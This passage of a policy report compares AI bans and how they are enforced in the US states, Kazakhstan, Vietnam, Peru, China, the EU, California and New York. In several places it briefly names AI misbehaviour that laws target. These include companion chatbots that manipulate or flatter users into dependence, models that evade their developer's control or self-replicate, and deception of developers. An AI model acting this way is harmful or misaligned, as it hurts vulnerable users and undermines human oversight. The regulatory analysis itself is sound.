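An effect test also needs an authority willing to apply it. In September 2025 the US housing department withdrew its guidance on disparate impact. The National Law Review describes this as a shift towards pursuing only intentional discrimination, and notes that the Fair Housing Act itself has not changed. The property company in Dallas would be less likely to face action from the department, but its rejected applicants could still sue.

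Most other American rules on automated decisions allow them under certain conditions. New York City, for instance, lets employers use AI to screen job applicants if they commission a bias audit every year and publish the results.

### Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Peru

Kazakhstan's law came into force on 18 January 2026. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) forbids people to create or operate AI systems with any of seven "functional capabilities". Five resemble entries on the EU's list:

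- manipulation that may cause harm
- exploitation of vulnerable people
- social scoring
- recognition of emotions without consent
- biometric classification for the purpose of discrimination

The remaining two are the illegal handling of personal data and the production of content that other Kazakh laws forbid.

Some of these bans are wider than the EU's. The ban on exploitation covers vulnerability due to age, disability, social status and "any other circumstances", so it could apply to a chatbot that exploits a user's loneliness to cause harm. The ban on emotion recognition applies in all settings, whereas the EU's applies only at work and in education. The ban on social scoring applies even if the score does not lead to bad treatment.

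The exceptions are wide too. A call centre could record its customers' emotions if they agreed. Any other Kazakh law can also authorise emotion recognition or social scoring, so the state can exempt itself by passing a statute.

It is unclear how literally to read the word "capabilities". Read literally, the law would prohibit a general chatbot that can guess a person's mood from a photograph, even if nobody asks it to. But several entries refer to a purpose or to consent, which depend on how people use a system, so an authority could reasonably treat most of the list as bans on particular uses.

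The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), signed on the same day, added related bans to the country's data-protection law. Nobody may build a database by improperly extracting personal data from public sources. This resembles the EU's ban on face scraping but covers every kind of personal data. Biometric identification in public places requires either the person's consent or one of several justifications, including public order, public health and morals. Police could justify most camera systems as serving "public order", and the amendment does not require a judge's approval.

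Kazakhstan's fines are small and are not tied to its list of bans as such. The consulting firm EY (2025) describes two new offences: failing to tell users that misleading content is synthetic, and failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system when harm results. For a first offence, the fine is about $127 for an individual and $850 for a large company, rising to $255 and $1,700 for a repeat within a year.

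Owners decide for themselves whether their system is high-risk. A company could therefore run a forbidden social-scoring system, class it as medium-risk and commit neither offence, as long as it did not mislead anyone with synthetic content. Other laws might still apply. The AI law also requires owners who identify a risk of a forbidden practice to act immediately, shutting the system down if necessary.

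Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, is less like the EU's. According to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it forbids using simulations of real people or events to deceive others intentionally and systematically, if this causes serious harm. It also forbids exploiting vulnerable groups, including children, the elderly, people with disabilities and ethnic minorities. Its list of prohibited acts does not mention social scoring, emotion recognition or live facial recognition.

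Two of Vietnam's bans protect the rest of the law. One forbids disabling or falsifying the human-oversight mechanisms that the law requires, and the other forbids concealing mandatory information or erasing mandatory labels. An engineer who secretly removed the override from a hospital's high-risk diagnostic system would break the first. Of all the bans in the four laws, this one comes closest to addressing the scientists' worry about losing control of AI, but it governs what people do to a system, not how the system behaves.

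The Vietnamese law also bans false content "capable of causing serious harm" to national security, public order or social safety. Officials can act before harm occurs, and "public order" is broad enough that they could apply it to political satire as well as to a fabricated emergency warning. Another provision prohibits using AI for acts that are already illegal, which adds no new limit on conduct but lets the authorities use the AI law's sanctions as well.

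Violators in Vietnam may face administrative penalties or criminal prosecution and may have to pay compensation. The law sets no amounts and leaves the details of administrative penalties to the government. An implementing decree took effect on 1 May 2026 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, also applies to foreign companies. Operators of systems that were already running on 1 March 2026 have another 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. The transitional article makes no exception for the bans, so an operator could claim extra time even for a forbidden use. The authorities can suspend an existing system during this period if it poses a risk of serious harm.

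Peru put its list in a regulation from the prime minister's office, the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). It forbids the use of AI for six purposes:

- manipulating or deceiving people in their decisions
- giving machines an autonomous ability to kill or injure in civilian settings
- mass surveillance that has no legal basis or has a disproportionate effect on fundamental rights
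- inferring traits such as race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data, or classifying people in ways that produce discriminatory or disproportionate results
- identifying people biometrically in real time to categorise them in public spaces
- predicting that a person will commit a crime, based on profiling or an assessment of personality

Peru's ban on crime prediction omits the word "solely", which limits the EU's ban. Peruvian police would therefore find it harder to avoid the ban by adding one relevant fact to a profile. But Peru's regulation separately allows AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in an existing crime, if the system starts from objective and verifiable facts and people can supervise and audit it.

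Peru's ban on live identification has many exceptions. Police may use it in preliminary investigations of murder, kidnapping and other serious offences, but also of money laundering, illegal mining and offences against the public administration. Unlike the EU regulation, Peru's does not require a judge to approve each use. It also permits inferring emotions at work or in schools under controls, treating the practice as high-risk rather than banning it.

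According to the law firm Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2026, and duties such as transparency and risk management phase in over one to four years. The bans have applied from the start.

A company unsure whether its system is forbidden can ask the Peruvian government's digital secretariat, and any member of the public can report a suspected violation online. The secretariat can request information and issue warnings, but it cannot fine anyone under the AI regulation. It must refer cases to other bodies, such as the data-protection authority, which can punish only what their own laws prohibit. A bill published by Peru's Congreso de la República would make violations of the AI law and its regulation punishable under each sector's existing rules, without creating a new regulator.

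### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil has been debating a list of AI bans since 2023 but has not adopted one. Its Bill 2338 would ban exploitative AI, social scoring and autonomous weapons, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2024. A lower-house vote planned for 27 May 2026 did not take place. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that deputies had postponed the vote until after the elections. The bill still had no voting date on 21 August, when the law firm TozziniFreire published *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

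South Korea regulates AI without a list of banned practices. Its Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care and hiring. The act therefore does not prohibit a Korean employer from using AI to read workers' emotions, although privacy law may.

Korea's bans on AI uses are in laws other than its AI statute. Its election law bans deepfake campaign material in the 90 days before a vote, and in 2024 parliament made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. A country whose AI statute lists no bans may therefore still have red lines.

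### Bans on a single use

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under its law, nobody may offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-taking, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The state's licensing department enforces the law with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

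The Illinois law is easier to apply than the Texas ban on encouraging self-harm. If a company advertises an "AI therapist" to people in Chicago and no licensed professional is involved, the department only has to establish that the company offered therapy. It does not have to prove what the company intended or that any patient suffered. The department already supervises therapists, so the legislature did not need to create a new authority.

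The law's narrow subject also leaves gaps. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company could relabel its AI therapist a "wellness companion" without changing the software, and the department would then have to show that the conversations still amounted to therapy. It is even less clear how the ban applies to a general chatbot whose maker never mentions mental health but whose users regularly confide in it.

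The ban arguably also does harm, because many people cannot afford a therapist or face a long wait for one, and for some of them an imperfect chatbot may be better than nothing. The Illinois legislature in effect decided that the danger of bad advice to people in crisis outweighs this benefit. It could have set safety tests for therapy chatbots instead, but someone would then have had to decide what counts as safe.

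### Criminal offences and takedown duties

Criminal law usually targets the person who misuses AI rather than the company that built it. The main federal example in the United States is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent, whether the images are genuine or made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For deepfakes of adults, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or that harm resulted, and the act exempts images that are a matter of public concern.

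Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this requirement. If a student posts a fake nude picture of a classmate, prosecutors can charge the student and the platform must delete the picture on request, but the act does not punish the company whose app generated it. Fast removal matters because a conviction a year later does not stop the picture from spreading. However, a platform with little time to check a request may delete lawful images to be safe.

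In the same session as its AI act, the Texas legislature passed separate bills on deepfakes and on their removal from social media, according to Gollwitzer's *Texas 89th Legislature* (2025).

The British government went further in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in Parliament in February 2025. The bill makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Police could therefore act against someone who has such a tool before finding any images. Like the Texas ban, the offence does not cover general image generators unless somebody has adapted them for this purpose. But it applies to private individuals, whom the EU's AI Act may not cover when they use a system at home.

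Peru changed its criminal code in April 2025. According to Osterling's *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial será agravante en la comisión de delitos* (2025), judges can now treat the misuse of AI as an aggravating circumstance in any offence, and the offence of child pornography expressly includes AI-made material. An aggravating circumstance increases the punishment for an existing offence without banning anything new. For example, a court can punish a fraudster who clones a voice more severely than one who imitates it without software. The main argument for this is that AI lets one offender deceive thousands of people, but the harsher sentence is hard to justify if the victim loses the same amount either way.

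The table compares the statutes and regulations with the pending Brazilian bill.

| Jurisdiction | Banned practices | Status | Who is bound | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Encouraging harm or crime, intentional discrimination, infringing constitutional rights, sexual abuse material; state social scoring and some biometric identification | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone, or only government bodies, depending on the ban | Up to $200,000 per violation, plus daily penalties, after 60 days to cure |
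| Kazakhstan | Seven functions, including manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition without consent | In force since 18 January 2026 | Anyone who creates or operates a system | AI fines of up to $1,700, not tied to the list |
| Peru | Six uses, including mass surveillance and crime prediction by profiling | In force since 22 January 2026 | Public bodies, companies and individuals, except for personal use | No fine of its own; referral to other authorities |
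| Vietnam | Harmful deception, exploitation, dangerous false content, disabling human oversight | In force since 1 March 2026, with delays for existing systems | Anyone involved with AI in Vietnam | Administrative or criminal; the law sets no amounts |
| Illinois | Therapy by AI | In force since August 2025 | Companies and licensed professionals | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| United States (federal) | Publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes | In force since May 2025; platform duty since May 2026 | Publishers and platforms | Up to two or three years in prison; federal enforcement against platforms |
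| Brazil | Exploitation, social scoring, autonomous weapons | Bill; no vote scheduled in August 2026 | Not settled | None yet |

### How federal action could displace American state bans

Federal law can override the bans in Texas and Illinois. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also pre-empt a whole subject, so that states may not regulate it even where no federal rule exists.

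When the governor of Texas signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) on 22 June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, tied to federal funding. In a statement attached to the act, he wrote that it was unclear what federal law would provide. If it prohibited state enforcement, Texas agencies were to make sure that "federal funding will not be compromised". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal on 1 July.

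President Donald Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states concerned. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so the Texas and Illinois bans remained in force.

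The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers unintended effects, on the ground that it might force AI models to give false answers. The Texas ban is less open to this objection because it covers only intentional discrimination. The order also asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety and a state's own use of AI. Under such a law, Texas would keep its bans on child abuse material and government social scoring, but its ban on encouraging self-harm might survive only where it protects children.

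A challenger can defeat a state ban in court by showing that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because a 1996 federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The same judge found that a related California ban on distributing such material violated the right to free speech. A ban on AI therapy could also face a free-speech challenge, since a chatbot's advice consists of words. Illinois could argue in response that states have long required a licence from people who give professional advice.

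Congress could remove the uncertainty, but its members have proposed very different laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would pre-empt state laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

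The outcome would depend largely on how courts read "development". Illinois regulates who may offer therapy, so its ban would probably survive. The Texas act forbids people both to develop and to deploy certain systems, and a court might suspend the ban on developing them but keep the ban on deploying them. Texas could also argue that its act covers finished systems, not the underlying models.

A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate that month.

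A federal power to block models would not necessarily replace the state bans it displaced, because a model can pass every safety test and still be used to run an unlicensed therapy service or a state agency's social-scoring system. If Congress overrode state bans on those uses without enacting its own, the uses would become legal wherever no older law forbids them.

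## China's content rules and pre-release filing

China has no general AI law and no single list of banned AI practices. Its limits are spread across government rules, each written for a particular technology or service, such as deepfakes, chatbots or AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, in Chinese 国家网信办), the internet regulator, issues most of them, often jointly with the police and other ministries. The rules rank below statutes but still bind companies. Many of the prohibitions concern what a system produces. A company that offers a public chatbot must test it for forbidden output and file it with the authorities.

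### What the rules forbid

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as archived by AGORA, a database of AI laws, took effect on 10 January 2023. They prohibit anyone from using the technology to make or spread information that other laws prohibit, or to endanger national security, harm the nation's image or disturb economic or social order. Providers and users also may not use it to produce fake news. The provisions do not define fake news, so officials decide what counts.

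The main rules on chatbots followed on 15 August 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or false and harmful. Services must also "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and providers must take steps against discrimination.

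A provider is responsible, as the producer, for the content its model generates. If a user gets a chatbot to write a pamphlet calling for a province to secede, the company must stop the output, adjust the model and report the matter to the authorities. The content ban works partly like a capability ban, because a company can comply only by training its model not to produce such text or filtering it out.

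Commercial and biometric uses have their own limits. According to 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by the law firm Han Kun, a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms bars companies from using consumers' preferences or buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Rules on facial recognition, in force since 1 June 2025, prohibit three practices, according to CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University:

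- using facial recognition as the only way to verify identity where another method would serve the same purpose
- misleading or coercing people into verifying their identity by face
- installing the equipment in private areas of public places, such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets

A landlord in Shanghai may install face recognition at the door, but must offer tenants who refuse it a convenient alternative, such as a key card. In public places, face recognition equipment must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. Unlike the EU's rules for live police searches, the Chinese measures do not require a judge to approve each use.

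Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a mark that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding these labels, or supplying tools for doing so. A provider may give a user a file without the visible mark if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months. The user must then declare and label the content when posting it online.

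### AI companions

The newest rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They do not apply to customer-service bots, work assistants or study tools that offer no such interaction.

China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, translated in full into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), include several prohibitions similar to the EU's ban on manipulation. A companion service may not encourage or glorify suicide, or psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. It may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not design a service with the goal of addicting users, controlling their psychology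 or replacing social contact.

These bans can cover a chatbot that exploits a user's loneliness, a vulnerability the EU's list leaves out. The authority would still have to decide when flattery is excessive and whether the chatbot caused a friendship to break down.

The ban on offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors is absolute and applies even with a parent's consent. For other companion services, users under 14 need a guardian's consent. The December 2025 draft also banned imitating the relatives of elderly users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final text omits this ban.

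*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for unclear definitions and for sorting vulnerable people by a single criterion. It proposes that the rules also consider a user's mental state, which would protect a severely depressed 30-year-old, who currently gets neither the safeguards for minors nor those for the elderly. However, the general duties do apply to such a user. If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

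### From training data to filing number

China's generative AI measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The measures do not define the phrase, but a general chatbot offered to the public would be hard to exclude.

The yardstick for the assessment is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company would proceed as follows:

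1. It samples each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It samples again after collection and filters what remains.
2. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. It also writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
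3. It runs the tests in the table below and corrects the model if it fails.
4. It applies through the local CAC office. Its papers must include materials on how it labels generated content.
5. When the filing is complete, it displays the model's name and filing number in the app or on the product page.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
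| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Generated content | 1,000 questions | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents the company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and it fails if it declines 16 of the 300.

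If an app only calls a model already on file, its developer registers with the local CAC office instead of going through the longer national filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

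Companion services need a further safety assessment before launch or before adding a companion feature, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider sends the report to the provincial CAC office, which reviews such reports every year. App stores must check that the assessment and filing are in order, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. A company that skips the filing may therefore lose its main route to customers.

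### What the authorities can order

After launch, officials can inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. If they find a larger security risk, the deep-synthesis provisions allow them to tell the company to stop registering new users or suspend other functions until it has dealt with the problem.

The authorities punish breaches of the generative AI measures under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws set no penalty, they can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text removed fines and the power to terminate a service, both of which were in the penalty article of the April 2023 draft, and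 reads this as an attempt to balance regulation with technological development.

The companion rules set their own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or a refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan for violations that endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. A large company could easily pay these fines, so the power to shut down the service is the stronger threat.

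### Binding rules, voluntary texts and the planned law

The ministries' measures are binding. The technical standard is formally only a recommendation, as the T in "GB/T" indicates, but companies can hardly ignore it in practice because, according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Its 2024 forerunner served as the standard for the assessment that the generative AI measures require, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

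The AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary. Version 1.0, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), proposes technical measures for models, data and computing facilities, and sets out what developers, users and government agencies should each do. Version 2.0, from September 2025, also names catastrophic risks and the loss of human control over AI, and a company that ignored its advice on them would not break any law. These risks resemble the dangers that Chinese and Western scientists described in their 2024 statement in Beijing, but the standard's list of 31 risks does not include self-replication, deception of developers or help with weapons of mass destruction.

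An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not ban any AI practice. The amendment also raised the law's highest fixed fines to 10 million yuan. This affects chatbots because the generative AI measures use this law's penalties.

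China plans a general AI law but has not published a date for it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised in July 2026 to speed up work on the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In November, the news site Caixin (财新网) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that China would accelerate "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation and still had no unified national statute. Meanwhile, local legislatures are writing their own AI rules, which the magazine 瞭望, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), describes as scouting the way for future safety regulation.

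### Services outside the rules

The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company in Hangzhou could train a model far more capable than its public one and let its own engineers use it for years without filing. It could also sell a chatbot without filing if it sold only to customers in Brazil. The facial-recognition rules have a similar gap, since they exempt research and the training of algorithms.

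The generative AI measures mention services offered through programming interfaces but not downloadable weights, so a developer that publishes a model's weights and runs no service could argue that the measures do not apply.

The measures let the CAC have non-compliant services blocked when foreign companies offer them to the mainland public. It is less clear whether the rules on AI companions apply to foreign services. 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, thought the draft's wording could cover services supplied from abroad. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), considers this unlikely under the final text, which does not mention foreign providers.

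Research is not completely excluded. Latham & Watkins also report that ethics-review measures issued in spring 2026 require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI activities may pose ethical risks. Some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. These measures establish a procedure but set no fixed limit on what a model may be able to do.

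### Censorship or a model for safety checks

Much of the system can be read as political censorship extended to a new medium. The standard requires at least 50 test questions on subversion but only 20 on privacy. It also requires a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the "socialist core values" group. Because a chatbot may not refuse certain questions about the political system, a company has to train it to give acceptable answers to them. CSET's note on the standard's forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, separates risks that other countries also recognise, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, from those specific to China's "tightly censored" internet.

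China's filing system can also be read as evidence that a government can require checks before release on a large scale. Advocates of global red lines want developers to show in advance that an AI system stays within its limits, and China already requires a version of this, with named risks, minimum sample sizes and numerical pass marks. More than a thousand services have completed the process, which answers the objection that no regulator could handle so many models, and China still has a large AI industry.

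Both readings can be correct, since the same procedure can test for dissent and for leaked medical records. It is less clear that the procedure could enforce limits on catastrophic risks. A pass rate of 90 percent allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for biased remarks but not for instructions on making a nerve agent. The score is also an average over all 31 risks, so if a bank of 2,000 questions contained 20 on privacy, a chatbot could fail all 20 and still pass. The company may also write the questions itself, although officials can use the same methods to check its results.

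The filing figures are also weak evidence of safety because the CAC's notice counts only the services that completed the process, not those that failed or gave up. It therefore cannot show how often the tests keep a dangerous product off the market. Regulators could add biological weapons or self-replication to the list of risks and demand a near-perfect score. They would then need specialists to design the tests, and would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, because a system could escape human control before its public release.

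## Limits on what AI models can do

Most AI bans govern what people do with a system. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not break any of the EU's ten prohibitions just by having that ability. It could also pass China's filing tests, because their list of risks does not include such weapons. The EU, California, New York and South Korea have laws for the most capable models, but these mainly require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. None of them forbids a named capability, and only the EU's lets an authority take a model off the market because of the danger it poses.

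### How few bans concern capabilities

The fullest count of such rules comes from the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues. It covers twenty jurisdictions where no domestic developer had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills directed at general-purpose AI. They recorded the provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The survey leaves out military and national-security rules, court judgments and most voluntary promises by companies.

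The search found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Only 24 of the survey's 127 prohibitions address a capability, and 19 of those come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. One prohibition covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capability. No prohibition sets a capability threshold, meaning a measurable level of ability at which the ban takes effect. A ban with such a threshold might forbid the release of any model that lets untrained people complete half the steps of making a toxin in a supervised trial.

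The survey records only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so it leaves out ordinary criminal law on weapons, even though using AI to make a chemical weapon is a crime in many places. The researchers also chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. A high count shows that a government has written a lot, not necessarily that its rules are strict.

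Older law explains part of the pattern. Schwab and colleagues found the most prohibitions in fields where existing law, such as criminal law or online-safety regulation, had already banned the conduct. A parliament can extend a law on intimate images to deepfakes with a short amendment, but it has no old law on dangerous model abilities to extend. The jurisdictions in the survey also have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license.

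Measurement is another obstacle, because a legislature that wants to ban a capability has to define how much of it is too much. The survey found 136 provisions on testing and verification, six of them binding. Most of the 136 specify a kind of test but not what result counts as a pass. Only two, both non-binding, call for tests of how much a model adds to what its user could already do. One is in the EU's code of practice and the other is in a document from the UK's AI Security Institute.

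Governments also describe the danger of losing control over AI differently, so a model could satisfy one government's text and fail another's. The Emirati ethics principles rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. An assessment framework in New South Wales, Australia, calls for limits on self-replication and a way to switch the system off in real time. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. Under the EU's code, developers should not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

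### The European Union's duties for the largest models

The EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP is not final. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
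- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack

The article does not set a level of risk at which the provider must keep the model off the market. A limit of this kind appears in the code of practice, published in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

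Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and that users can easily get around its refusals. If the company has signed the code, it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It has already written a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers and explains which it will accept.
2. It compares the test results with these tiers, allowing a margin for what the tests may have missed.
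3. If the risk is too high, it holds the model back and adds safeguards, such as filters on chemistry questions.
4. It tests again, and releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

This is the closest the EU comes to a capability ban for frontier models. But the company writes the tiers and decides whether its own model meets them, and it makes that decision when commercial pressure to release is strongest.

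The code is also voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting acknowledge in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and a company may demonstrate compliance in another way. Schwab and colleagues add that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only an official European standard could do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU. If a signatory released the nerve-agent model anyway, the Commission would therefore have to show that the company had breached the Act's own duties, for example by failing to mitigate the risk, and the broken commitment would be useful evidence of that.

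The Commission has had the power to act on such a breach since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

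The AI Office started with a milder measure, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A company does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so an order to withdraw one is likely to come after people have begun using it. Such an order can still work if the model runs only on the company's servers. If the company has published the weights, a recall cannot remove the copies on other people's computers.

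### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York's act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk.

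Under that definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
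- evade the control of its developer or user

The list closely matches the dangers that scientists named in their 2024 Beijing statement. But SB 53 requires disclosure rather than setting the red lines the scientists wanted. The developer of the nerve-agent model would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment and could not lie about the result, but nobody could use SB 53 to stop it from releasing the model.

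The requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks comes close to a ban. A company that publicly promises not to release a model above a certain danger level is therefore legally bound by that promise. However, the company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and a company that never made the promise has no such duty. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold.

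New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to JD Supra. An earlier print of the bill, from the New York State Senate, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime the model committed largely on its own. It also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, so a judge could have kept the nerve-agent model off the market.

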